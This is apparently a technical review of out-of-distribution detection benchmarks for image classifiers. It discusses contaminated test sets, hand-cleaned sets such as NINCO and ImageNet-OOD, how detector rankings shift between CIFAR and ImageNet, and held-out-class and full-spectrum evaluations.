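Current detectors probably accept fewer than 95% of these images because many of the objects are small or partly hidden. A better model would come closer to 95%.

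These rates are for a classifier with 1,000 classes and do not apply to CIFAR-10, which has ten. Textures can be a quarter ID for ImageNet but entirely OOD for CIFAR-10, because zebras and honeycombs, for example, are ImageNet classes but not CIFAR-10 classes. In Yang and colleagues' counts, the worst case for CIFAR-10 is Tiny ImageNet, where a perfect detector would have a measured miss rate of 11.5%. The figure for CIFAR-100 is 23.8%.

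Contamination also penalises better detectors more. It raises the measured miss rate by c × (a − f), and a good detector has a high a and a low f. If c = 0.4, a strong detector that misses 20% of the true OOD images and accepts 90% of the ID ones has a measured miss rate of 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 90 = 48%. A weak detector that misses 45% and accepts 50% has a measured miss rate of 47%. The weak detector appears slightly better, although it is worse at both rejecting OOD images and accepting ID ones.

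Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a pole beside an empty desert road. A Vision Transformer recognised the pole, an ImageNet class, with enough confidence that its detector accepted the image. The benchmark counts this as a miss. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing, so its confidence was low, which the benchmark counts as a success.

Removing the ID images from the samples and running the same Vision Transformer again lowered the miss rate on Places by 19.6 points with MSP and by 26.3 with the Mahalanobis detector. On Species, a set of wildlife photographs, the miss rate fell by 25.6 and 33.2 points. Contamination had therefore made the Mahalanobis detector's advantage over MSP look about seven points smaller on each set. For one strong detector on Species, more than 85% of the images counted as misses contained ImageNet objects.

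### NINCO and ImageNet-OOD

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult test set requires checking the images by hand. A program that could reliably filter out images of known classes would already have solved the problem that the test poses. Their hand-built test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 classes.

The three authors inspected every image themselves instead of hiring labellers. Since it is hard to keep 1,000 classes in mind, they displayed a Vision Transformer's five most likely ImageNet classes beside each image. They deleted an image if any ImageNet object was even partly visible or if they were unsure. They also deleted images without the intended object, such as photographs of animal tracks.

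Hand inspection produced a fairly small dataset, with about 92 images per class. NINCO's classes are deliberately varied and difficult, so the average miss rate on it does not estimate how often a detector would fail on any natural mix of images. More than half the classes are species from iNaturalist. Seeing a network's predictions may also have made the inspectors more likely to notice objects that the network recognises.

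An easier remedy is to clean the existing sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues also released the 2,715 OOD images that remained after cleaning their samples of eleven older test sets. Researchers can use these images to check whether contamination affected an earlier result.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, raise a different objection to NINCO. Most of its images come from outside ImageNet, so they may differ from ImageNet pictures in style as well as content, and a detector could exploit that difference. Their own test set uses ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that contains the 1,000 standard classes, so the ID and OOD images went through the same collection process. They narrowed down its classes in four steps:

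1. Remove the 1,000 ID classes and every class above or below them in the WordNet hierarchy. "Frozen dessert" goes because it includes ice cream, an ID class.
2. Remove all living things, because WordNet's links between them are unreliable. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, for example, but WordNet does not connect the two.
3. Remove classes that fit a broader version of an ID class. If a network learns only "dog" and "vehicle", it may in effect separate animals from vehicles, and then it is unclear whether a cat should count as OOD.
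4. Compare the remaining classes with similar ID classes by eye. This removes pairs such as viola and violin, which look nearly identical in photographs.

The fourth step took 20 hours and left 637 classes. After another six hours of removing mislabelled pictures, the dataset had 31,807 images, more than five times as many as NINCO. It contains no animals or plants, so it can't be used to test whether a detector notices a new species. The final check was much quicker than NINCO's. If one person did it, six hours allowed less than 0.7 seconds per image. An audit like the one of the older sets would show how much contamination remains.

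Researchers have adopted the cleaner sets but still use the contaminated ones. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, but also ImageNet-O, which is about one-fifth ID. OpenOOD v1.5 uses NINCO and SSB-hard as its near-OOD group for ImageNet, and Park and colleagues still used this pair in 2026. If SSB-hard is contaminated at the rate the audit found, a perfect detector would have an average miss rate of about 20% across the two sets. OpenOOD's copy of SSB-hard has 980 of the original 1,000 classes, so the figure may differ a little.

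### A trained class labelled as OOD

Inspecting the test images can miss faults in the model's training data or the detector's reference data. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found such a fault in a test with scanned documents, where a detector had an AUROC of 32.6%, far worse than guessing. The test treated memos as OOD, but both the training data and the reference data included memos. The detector scores documents by their distance from the reference data, so it correctly rated memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

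Balachandran turned this case into a check that needs no retraining. It uses the network's internal features and flags a test if both of these conditions hold:

- A simple linear classifier that sees the ID and OOD labels separates the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 95%.
- The better of two ordinary detectors, which see only ID data, has an AUROC below 65%.

A trained class is usually easy to separate with labels because the network has learned to distinguish it from the others. It is hard for the detectors because its images are part of the reference data. A new class can be equally hard for the detectors but usually isn't as easy to separate with labels. In a text dataset, the detectors were close to chance on a held-out newsgroup about Mac hardware, but the linear classifier reached only 88.2%.

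Balachandran tested the check on 20 deliberate leaks, using two types of network trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The check caught 18 of them, and both misses involved CIFAR-10's cats. It also correctly passed 31 of 32 clean tests. Twenty of the clean tests used the same network and OOD class as the leaked versions and differed only in the detector's reference data. The check passed all 20, which is strong evidence that it responds to the leak itself. The 52 tests share just four trained networks, so the exact success rates are uncertain.

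Balachandran then applied the check to 24 standard dataset pairs. It flagged only one, CIFAR-10 images shown to a CIFAR-100 network. That pair is difficult but has no leak, and it had also caused the one false alarm in the controlled tests. The usual image benchmarks therefore seem free of this fault.

The check cannot replace looking at the images. STL-10 passed it as an OOD set for CIFAR-10, although the two share nine of their ten classes. The better detector's AUROC on STL-10 was 77% with one network and 80% with the other. A detector that caught every image of the one new class and treated the other nine classes like ordinary CIFAR-10 images would have an AUROC of only about 55%. The higher scores mean that the detector was also flagging images of familiar classes because they came from another source.

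*Testing the Test* (2026) proposes a separate check for experiments that hold out one class of a dataset as the anomaly. Its index measures how much the held-out class mixes with the remaining classes among its nearest neighbours. For raw pixels, the index is 0.76 on CIFAR-10 and 0.24 on Fashion-MNIST. Several held-out CIFAR-10 classes scored below chance and others well above it, so the result depends heavily on which class is held out. Balachandran tried the index on the 52 controlled tests, and it separated leaked tests from clean ones no better than guessing. The leaked classes formed their own clusters instead of mixing with their neighbours, so the two checks find different faults.

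### Who decides the borderline cases

Even careful inspection requires a definition of each class. Yang and colleagues treat every CIFAR-100 image as OOD for CIFAR-10, including pickup trucks, which CIFAR-10's truck class excludes. If a CIFAR-10 network confidently labels a pickup as a truck, that counts as an error, although many people would use the same label. Pickups make up only 100 of CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images, so they can change the miss rate by at most one percentage point. Such questions come up far more often with ImageNet, whose classes are much finer.

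For NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues used WordNet definitions, dictionaries and Wikipedia to decide whether an image belonged to an in-distribution (ID) class. They rejected any image that fit even one of the class's keywords. A Sumatran orangutan can't count as out-of-distribution (OOD) because "orangutan" is a keyword, even though the scientific name in the same list refers only to the Bornean species. A northern elephant seal can count as OOD because features such as its lack of visible ears distinguish it from ImageNet's sea lions.

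Some of the resulting distinctions are very fine. The best detector in their study missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often took for sea lions, and 69% of the pictures of spaghetti bolognese, which the network confused with carbonara. The seals are a fair test, since a network trained on ImageNet-21k identified them as fur seals 92% of the time. Whether a detector needs to flag the bolognese depends on the application.

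Images with a known class in the background are harder to judge. One photograph in the audit shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, in front of oranges, which are. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider it unfair to penalise a model for confidently recognising the oranges. But CIFAR's labellers had to choose pictures with one prominent object, and by that standard this is a picture of a flying fox. A warning would be more useful than the answer "orange" to a user who wants to know the main subject. NINCO leaves out such pictures, which avoids the dispute but also means that it doesn't test a situation real systems will meet.

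Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky describe another approach, which counts an image as OOD whenever the classifier gets it wrong. Somebody still has to decide whether "truck" is a wrong answer for a pickup. In published benchmarks, the few people who built the dataset decide this, but a deployed system may need a different answer. A road toll that charges trucks more should treat that label as an error, while a traffic counter can accept it. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing results for each class, which lets readers leave out the classes whose labels don't suit their intended use.

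## Large comparisons of detectors across benchmarks

Detectors that do best on the CIFAR-10 tests often rank lower on other benchmarks. In the largest comparison, ASH had the best near-OOD score of 19 detectors on ImageNet but ranked 16th on CIFAR-10, while KNN, the best on CIFAR-10, ranked 15th on ImageNet. Rankings also change with the outliers, the network, the amount of training data and the tuning, so testing on a bigger dataset doesn't by itself show which detector is best.

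### Tuning on one outlier set and testing on another

In *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) argued that earlier tests were too optimistic because researchers tuned and tested detectors on the same outliers. They instead trained each detector on the ID data, set its threshold and other options using one outlier dataset, and tested whether it could detect images from a different outlier dataset. For example, a CIFAR-10 detector might be tuned on noise and tested on Tiny ImageNet.

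Six datasets each served as the ID data, from handwritten digits to the 96×96 photographs of STL-10. Each method was tested on the same 308 combinations, with equal numbers of ID and OOD images, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

As a control, Shafaei and colleagues trained a binary classifier to separate in-distribution images from the outliers used for tuning. It was nearly perfect on those two datasets, but its average accuracy dropped to 68% when the outliers came from a third dataset. Of the detectors being compared, ODIN was the strongest on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy was below 80%.

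Their measure is stricter than AUROC because the threshold, as well as the score, has to work on outliers that weren't used for tuning. If a detector is tuned on noise that is easy to separate, many thresholds work equally well, and the chosen one may be useless against photographs of new objects, which is also a problem for deployed systems.

The rankings depended on the dataset. On small greyscale pictures of digits and clothing, a simple rule that measures raw-pixel distance to the nearest training images matched or beat the other methods. On the larger photographs, it performed close to chance. Most detectors also got much worse when CIFAR-100 replaced CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, although the two datasets have the same image size and number of images. This suggests that having more classes makes detection harder.

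### Sixteen dataset pairs

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared several detectors using the same network design (a ResNet-34) and training schedule. They paired CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as ID data with seven OOD sets and removed pairs with too many shared classes, which left 16. They did not use OOD images to tune any detector. The table shows the number of pairs on which each detector had the highest AUROC.

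| Comparison | All training data | A tenth of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 | 3 |

Mahalanobis looks like a fairly clear winner with all the training data, so "no true state of the art" is a little strong for that column. But many of its wins were tiny. It and ODIN were within a point of each other on all six pairs with SVHN as the ID data. And six of the 16 pairs use ODIN's badly resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images.

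The reversal with less data is more convincing. Mahalanobis uses a covariance matrix, which records how each pair of internal features varies together, and Tajwar and colleagues attribute the method's decline to the difficulty of estimating this matrix from few images. The detector that performs best on full CIFAR-10 could therefore be the wrong choice for a hospital with a few hundred scans per disease.

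Tuning can also change which detector scores higher. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, Mahalanobis scored 88.1% and ODIN 81.2%. When both were tuned on SVHN images, ODIN scored 96.2% and Mahalanobis 94.3%.

Tajwar and colleagues also built two toy datasets of points on a plane to argue that the inconsistency is fundamental:

- **Outliers far from everything:** the OOD points lie beyond one of the two ID classes, on the side away from the boundary between them. A linear classifier is more confident there than on its own data, so MSP scores 0%. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training point scores 100%.
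- **Outliers near the boundary:** the OOD points lie between the classes, close to a few stray ID points. MSP is unsure there and scores 100%. The distance detector takes the stray points as a sign of familiarity and scores 32.5%.

The examples explain well how two reasonable detectors can each fail where the other succeeds, but they don't prove that every detector must fail on one of the two datasets. A distance rule in the paper's appendix, which averages over all the points in a class, scores 100% on the second dataset. It should also solve the first, where the outliers are far from both classes.

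### OpenOOD's results on CIFAR and ImageNet

The first version of *OpenOOD* compared 35 methods but ran each only once. For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods, training each three times with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a subset of 200 ImageNet classes. For the full 1,000 classes (ImageNet-1K), they mostly started from one pretrained ResNet-50.

Most of the methods are post-hoc, which means that they compute a score from a classifier that somebody has already trained. Much of what follows turns on KNN, the nearest-neighbour detector, and on two methods that change the feature values before scoring:

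- **ReAct** cuts off unusually large feature values, then computes the energy score from the resulting logits.
- **ASH** sets most of an image's feature values to zero, adjusts the rest, and then also uses the energy score.

The table gives near-OOD and then far-OOD AUROC, in percent, from version 1.5.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
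| ODIN | 82.9 / 88.0 | 79.9 / 79.3 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| ViM | 88.7 / 93.5 | 75.0 / 81.7 | 72.1 / 92.7 |
| KNN | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ReAct | 87.1 / 90.4 | 80.8 / 80.4 | 77.4 / 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.8 / 96.0 | 88.3 / 81.4 | not run |

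ASH is 12.7 points worse than MSP on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets but 2.2 points better on ImageNet's. KNN is 2.6 points better than MSP on the CIFAR-10 sets but 4.9 points worse on the ImageNet ones. Mahalanobis, which did best in most of Tajwar and colleagues' comparisons, is far behind on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

Outlier Exposure came closest to winning consistently. It had the best near-OOD score on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, where it reached 84.8%. Zhang and colleagues attribute its CIFAR-100 result to training outliers that resemble one of the near-OOD sets, Tiny ImageNet. On ImageNet-200's far-OOD sets, it scored slightly lower than MSP (89.0% against 90.1%).

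In *OpenOOD*, published a year before version 1.5, Outlier Exposure scored 76.4% on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, and MCD, which also trains on outliers, scored 25.7%. In version 1.5 they scored 94.8% and 91.0%. *OpenOOD* had used all of Tiny ImageNet as training outliers, including pictures of CIFAR classes, and had not tuned the two methods for such data. Its conclusion that extra data seems unnecessary was therefore premature.

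### The rank correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n methods without ties, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a method's two ranks. Zhang and colleagues ran 19 post-hoc methods on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K, and their near-OOD scores give these ranks:

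| Method | Rank on CIFAR-10 | Rank on ImageNet-1K | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 1 | 15 | 196 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| ViM | 3 | 14 | 121 |
| TempScale | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| MSP | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| OpenMax | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Energy | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| MaxLogit | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| ReAct | 9 | 2 | 49 |
| Mahalanobis | 10 | 17 | 49 |
| ODIN | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| SHE | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| RankFeat | 13 | 18 | 25 |
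| KL-Matching | 14 | 5 | 81 |
| DICE | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| ASH | 16 | 1 | 225 |
| Mahalanobis ensemble | 17 | 19 | 4 |
| Gram matrices | 18 | 16 | 4 |
| GradNorm | 19 | 13 | 36 |

The last column sums to 824, so:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 824) / (19 × 360) = 0.28

This correlation is weak. It is the same on the far-OOD sets for 17 of the methods (all but DICE and SHE). Adding the seven methods that change the training and also have ImageNet results lowers the near-OOD correlation to 0.14.

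Nineteen methods are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 0.65, which is compatible with no relationship or a moderately strong one, but not with close agreement. KNN and ASH contribute about half of the total, and without them the correlation rises to 0.55. The methods are also not independent. For instance, TempScale is MSP with the logits divided by a constant. The methods ranked fourth to eighth on CIFAR-10 are within 0.6 points of each other, so their order is partly due to chance.

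The individual reversals are stronger evidence than the correlation. KNN beat ASH by 15.4 points on CIFAR-10, but ASH beat KNN by 7.1 points on ImageNet. The standard deviation over the three CIFAR-10 runs was 0.2 points for KNN and 1.0 for ASH.

### Is CIFAR-10 too small, or just too different?

The same calculation for the other small benchmarks shows that CIFAR-10 results are an unusually poor predictor of ImageNet results. The last column leaves out the five methods with the lowest near-OOD scores on CIFAR-100: RankFeat, Gram matrices, GradNorm and the two Mahalanobis versions ranked 10th and 17th above.

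| Smaller benchmark | Correlation with ImageNet-1K, all 19 methods | Correlation for the 14 stronger methods |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | −0.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

CIFAR-100's images are as small as CIFAR-10's and it takes the same compute to run, but its ranking of detectors is much closer to ImageNet's. Low resolution therefore can't be the only reason CIFAR-10's ranking differs from ImageNet's. The number of classes is a plausible cause, since Shafaei and colleagues also found a large drop between the two CIFAR sets.

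Most of CIFAR-100's advantage comes from identifying the bad methods. Among the 14 stronger ones, CIFAR-100 results are a poor predictor of which will do best on ImageNet. Correlations usually shrink when the range of methods is narrower, but a researcher would be choosing a detector from this narrower range. ImageNet-200 results are a better predictor here, though ImageNet-200 has the advantage of sharing its classes and OOD test sets with ImageNet-1K.

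Results on ImageNet are also unstable. In *OpenOOD*, KNN had the highest near-OOD score on ImageNet, 80.8% compared with 69.3% for MSP. A year later, in version 1.5, it scored below MSP. Both versions used a ResNet-50, but version 1.5 replaced the four near-OOD test sets with two different ones. For the 13 post-hoc methods with ImageNet results in both versions, the rank correlation between near-OOD results is 0.11. On CIFAR-10, where the near-OOD sets stayed almost the same, it is 0.86.

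One of the four older sets, ImageNet-O, may have contributed to this. It contains images selected because a ResNet-50 had confidently assigned them to an ImageNet class, which puts any confidence score from a ResNet-50 at a disadvantage. A ranking on ImageNet thus depends on the choice of outliers at least as much as a ranking on CIFAR-10 does.

### Why a method can help on one dataset and hurt on another

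Park and colleagues found a reason why results don't carry over from one benchmark to another. They divided each image's feature vector h by ‖h‖^α, where ‖h‖ is the vector's length. At α = 0 the vector is unchanged, and at α = 1 every image's vector has the same length.

Making all the vectors the same length raised ReAct's average AUROC from 89.3% to 92.1% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 88.1% to 62.3% on ImageNet-200. Vector length seems to mostly hurt detection on CIFAR-10 but to be essential on ImageNet-200, so testing this change only on CIFAR-10 would have made it look like an improvement while missing the large drop on the bigger dataset.

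Their own 2026 detector, FOLD, has the same sensitivity. It uses the curvature of the energy function, which simplifies to:

S(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ × ‖wᵢ − w̄‖²

Here pᵢ is the probability of class i after the rescaling, wᵢ is the final layer's list of weights for that class, and w̄ is the average of these lists weighted by the probabilities. The score is close to 0 when one class gets nearly all the probability, and high when the probability is spread over classes with very different weights. FOLD is therefore similar to MSP, but it also depends on how different the competing classes are. It works best with α near 1 on CIFAR and near 0.2 on ImageNet.

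A detector's performance also depends on the type of network. Zhang and colleagues found that ASH and ReAct, the two best post-hoc methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, got much worse with transformers, while relative Mahalanobis was better suited to them. Shafaei and colleagues found something similar in 2018. ODIN and MSP worked better with an older network than with a ResNet, even though the ResNet was the better classifier on average.

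### The case for small benchmarks

Small benchmarks make it practical to test methods that require training. In *OpenOOD*, training and testing on CIFAR-100 took 46 minutes for G-ODIN, which retrains the network with a modified final layer, and 58 minutes for ARPL, another training method. Zhang and colleagues did not have the resources to run three of their training methods on ImageNet. If researchers tested only on ImageNet, they would tend to study only post-hoc methods, and many groups could not take part.

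Repeated runs also show how much a detector's score varies. On CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, Mahalanobis had a standard deviation of 2.4 points over three runs, so a single run could easily move it several places in the ranking. The ImageNet-1K results come from single runs, so they don't show this variation. CIFAR-10 results had a correlation of 0.86 between the two versions of OpenOOD, which suggests they are fairly repeatable from one year to the next.

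But repeatable results on CIFAR-10 may not hold on other datasets. The retraining methods are the best reason to keep CIFAR-10, yet their gains there mostly failed to transfer. LogitNorm, which stops the network from raising its confidence by making all its logits larger, scored 92.3% on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, 4.3 points above MSP. On ImageNet-1K, it was 1.4 points below MSP. RotPred, which also trains the network to recognise rotated images, beat MSP by 4.7 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 0.5 on ImageNet-1K.

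This comparison is a little unfair to the training methods. Zhang and colleagues trained every network in full on CIFAR, but on ImageNet-1K they used official networks for some methods and only fine-tuned a standard network for the others. On ImageNet-200, where they also trained in full, RotPred was still 1.8 points behind MSP on near-OOD sets, but 2.4 points ahead on far-OOD sets.

CIFAR-10 is useful for finding bugs, measuring how much results vary by chance, and trying out ideas that need retraining, but its results are a poor basis for choosing a detector for another dataset. CIFAR-100 takes no more compute and is better at exposing weak methods, while ImageNet-200 is better for comparing strong ones. A claim that one detector is generally better needs results on several in-distribution datasets and more than one kind of network.

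### How much room is left on CIFAR-10

In its 2026 results, FOLD has an average AUROC of 92.5% over CIFAR-10's two near-OOD and four far-OOD sets. KNN, from 2022, has 92.2%, so four years of work on post-hoc methods raised the average by 0.3 points on this benchmark. KNN still has the better FPR95, at 27.5% against FOLD's 29.4%.

FOLD's lead is clearer across four ID datasets, where it averages 87.2% against KNN's 86.2%. However, Park and colleagues also tested a version that chooses α automatically from ID images alone, and it averaged 86.2%, the same as KNN. Much of FOLD's advantage therefore depends on choosing α well for each dataset.

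Methods that change the training do considerably better on CIFAR-10. LogitNorm's far-OOD score in version 1.5 was 96.7%. Over all six sets, the published averages work out to 95.3% for LogitNorm and 95.6% for Outlier Exposure. The best CIFAR-10 scores came from methods published by 2022.

### How much room is left on ImageNet

*Fi-ImageNet-1k*, by Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), takes its outliers from ImageNet itself. Some of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are mislabelled, and some of those show things outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". These images went through the same collection process as the ID images, so a detector can't succeed by detecting a different source.

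An earlier relabelling project had left 2,597 validation images without a class. Two trained annotators examined each one independently, with five kinds of evidence:

1. a description written by the AI model GPT-5.4
2. the results of a reverse image search
3. the original ImageNet label
4. the ImageNet classes that a vision-language model (a network that matches pictures with text) ranked closest to the image
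5. the classes that people often confuse with the original label

If the two annotators disagreed, a third joined them, and they kept only the images on which all three agreed. This left 655 OOD images of 522 different things. Another 962 images showed an ImageNet class, and 980 remained ambiguous. Even among the 474 images that the earlier project had marked as having no ImageNet class, 42% contained one.

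Rozumnyi and colleagues then ran 21 post-hoc detectors on EVA02-L, a large transformer that correctly classifies 91.5% of the relabelled validation images. The table shows the lowest FPR95 (here, the share of OOD images that a detector accepts) among the 21 detectors on each of the selected test sets.

| OOD test set | Best detector | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | ViM | 1.2 |
| OpenImage-O | Mahalanobis++ | 5.8 |
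| NINCO | Mahalanobis++ | 16.9 |
| ImageNet-OOD | NECO | 18.8 |
| Places | NNGuide | 25.3 |
| SSB-hard | ViM | 33.1 |
| Species | Mahalanobis | 40.2 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Mahalanobis++ | 65.0 |

Detectors make few errors on the plant images, but their miss rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k is 3.8 times their miss rate on NINCO. With 655 images, the sampling error is less than four points, far too small to explain the gap. Known classes in the test images inflate some of the other rates, especially on Places and Species.

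In the full comparison, seven detectors came first on at least one of the 15 test sets, even though the network and the ID images stayed the same. Picking the winner separately for each set also makes these figures optimistic, because a user has to choose one detector in advance.

Changing the network made a bigger difference than changing the detector. With EVA02-L, the best AUROCs were 96.7% on NINCO and 92.7% on SSB-hard. With OpenOOD's standard ResNet-50, the best post-hoc detector, ASH, averaged 78.2% over the two sets. But EVA02-L was also trained on ImageNet-21k, the source of SSB-hard's classes, so its training data probably included many of the objects that were meant to be unfamiliar.

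The 65% miss rate does not estimate how often a detector would fail in ordinary use, because ImageNet's original labellers had already mislabelled every image in Fi-ImageNet-1k, and 55% of the images show a close relative of the class on the label, such as a different breed. The training images probably contain similar mistakes, so a network may have learned the wrong label for some of these objects.

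The best results on these images came from vision-language models. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, then flagged an image if it matched these names better than the ImageNet names. The lowest miss rate was 51.3%, but it fell to 6.0% when they supplied the correct names of the 522 objects in the test. This shows that the model could distinguish most of these objects from the ImageNet classes when given the right names, though a usable detector couldn't rely on having such a list in advance.

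## Evidence on whether benchmark scores predict detection in use

A high score on the CIFAR-10 suites is weak evidence that a detector will work well in use. Scores drop sharply when the unfamiliar object is closely related to a trained class, or when blurred and restyled pictures count as normal. Almost all of this evidence comes from other, more realistic benchmarks, because published observations of deployed detectors are very scarce.

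### What a detector should flag

Ahmed and Courville object that detectors can score well on the standard suites by reacting to changes they should ignore. An object classifier should keep working when the camera or compression setting changes, but every answer it can give is wrong when the image shows a new kind of object. Switching to another dataset changes both at once, and their pixel-statistics baseline scored well by reacting to the first kind of change.

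What counts as new content depends on the task. For example, a scene classifier should treat a kitchen with a bed in the middle as an anomaly, but an object classifier should recognise the bed as usual. If the kitchen made the object classifier less certain, it would be relying on bedroom surroundings to recognise beds.

They also list uses for a detector. A website that identifies species should send a possible new species to an expert, and a diagnostic tool should not classify a new disease as a known one. A self-driving car could make a dangerous decision if it mistook a new type of vehicle for one that moves differently. In these cases the unfamiliar thing looks much like the familiar ones, unlike the house numbers used to test detectors trained on CIFAR-10.

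### Held-out classes

Ahmed and Courville imitate such cases with the held-out-class test that their pixel-statistics baseline failed on CIFAR-10. They also run the test on STL-10 and on five groups of similar ImageNet classes. The table shows MSP's average precision in percent.

| Dataset or group | Classes | Chance | MSP | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 96.0 |
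| STL-10 | 10 | 10.0 | 21.1 | 85.8 |
| Hounds | 12 | 8.3 | 23.9 | 85.1 |
| Cars | 10 | 10.0 | 21.5 | 77.2 |
| Snakes | 9 | 11.1 | 18.6 | 69.7 |
| Spiders | 6 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 68.4 |
| Fungi | 6 | 16.7 | 42.6 | 88.2 |

Scores varied widely between classes, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10, MSP reached 49.1% for deer but 14.1% for automobiles, presumably because the network had learned to recognize trucks. Among the cars, it reached 11.1% for ambulances, barely above chance. ODIN was only slightly better than MSP on average.

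Training the network to recognise how an image has been rotated, alongside its usual task, raised the CIFAR-10 average by 5.3 points. The improvement was again smaller on harder data, at most 1.7 points on the five ImageNet groups.

Holding out a class removes most differences in image source, but not all. Photos of ringneck snakes usually show them held in someone's hand, and photos of race cars are mostly taken on race tracks. A detector could respond to the hand instead of the snake. Ahmed and Courville hold out every class in turn so that a quirk of one class doesn't determine the result.

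Zhang and colleagues object instead that splitting one dataset leaves very few classes on either side. They prefer to test CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-100, which adds 100 new classes. This gives more variety but mixes difficult cases with easy ones. A CIFAR-10 network that reliably flags apples and mountains as out-of-distribution may still miss pickup trucks.

### When a change in appearance deserves a warning

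Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, ask instead whether a change in the data affects the model's behaviour. On this view, a blurred photograph should trigger a warning if the blur makes the classifier fail, even though the object is familiar.

Their score combines a model of the training data with the classifier's own sensitivity:

S(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

Here f is the model's output, such as the probability of its top class, and p is the density of the training data. The gradient ∇f measures how the output changes with a small change in each input value, and Δf is the sum of f's second derivatives. S averages zero over the training distribution.

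For example, suppose each input is a pair of numbers (a, b), both drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model computes f = a − b. The score is then S = b − a. If every input moves by (1, 1), the average of S stays at 0 and the model's output doesn't change. If every input moves by (1, −1), the average of S falls to −2 and the output rises by 2. Both shifts are equally unusual under a density model.

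Kozyra and Reinert found this pattern in a similar experiment. Their score and the model's errors both peaked when the data moved in the sensitive direction, while a density score hardly varied with direction.

However, the score could miss a new object that the classifier confidently mislabels, which is the failure that worries Ahmed and Courville most. This could happen because where a classifier is extremely confident, its output is nearly flat and ∇f is close to zero.

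Zhang and colleagues take the opposite view and count a blurred image of a dog as in-distribution. They argue that a system that rejects every blurred image loses the benefit of a robust classifier.

Their own results weaken this argument. A ResNet-50 classified 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, but only 54.4% of the combined set after they added corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the same classes. The dataset sizes imply that it was right on only about 35% of the added images, so a warning on those would usually have been justified.

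Both sides have a point because they want different things from the detector. A biologist looking for new species needs the detector to ignore blur, while a hospital that wants to catch wrong diagnoses may need a warning about a badly exposed scan. The standard AUROC doesn't cleanly measure success at either task, since it treats every image from the other source as an anomaly, regardless of how the classifier handles it.

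### Full-spectrum tests

In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) proposed a test in line with Ahmed and Courville's view. The test adds covariate-shifted pictures of the trained classes to the ID group, so the detector must accept them while still rejecting new content. Zhang and colleagues built a version for ImageNet. The table shows the AUROC of MSP, in percent.

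| Training data | OOD images | Standard test | Full-spectrum test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Printed letters (notMNIST) | 88.8 | 32.5 |
| MNIST | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 99.4 | 39.7 |
| ImageNet | Near-OOD sets | 76.0 | 60.8 |
| ImageNet | Far-OOD sets | 85.2 | 72.3 |

The digit test is very severe. Its added images, house numbers from SVHN and scanned digits from USPS, make up 78% of the ID group. The network is small and was trained on black-and-white handwriting, so it probably misreads many of the house numbers, and low confidence on them may be appropriate.

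The ImageNet version is fairer. The AUROC for a mixed ID group is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts, so the result for the added images alone can be calculated. With 45,000 ordinary and 50,000 added images, MSP's AUROC on the added ones is about 47% for near-OOD and 61% for far-OOD. The near-OOD figure means that MSP was slightly more likely to flag a drawing or a blurred photograph of a known object than an image of a new object.

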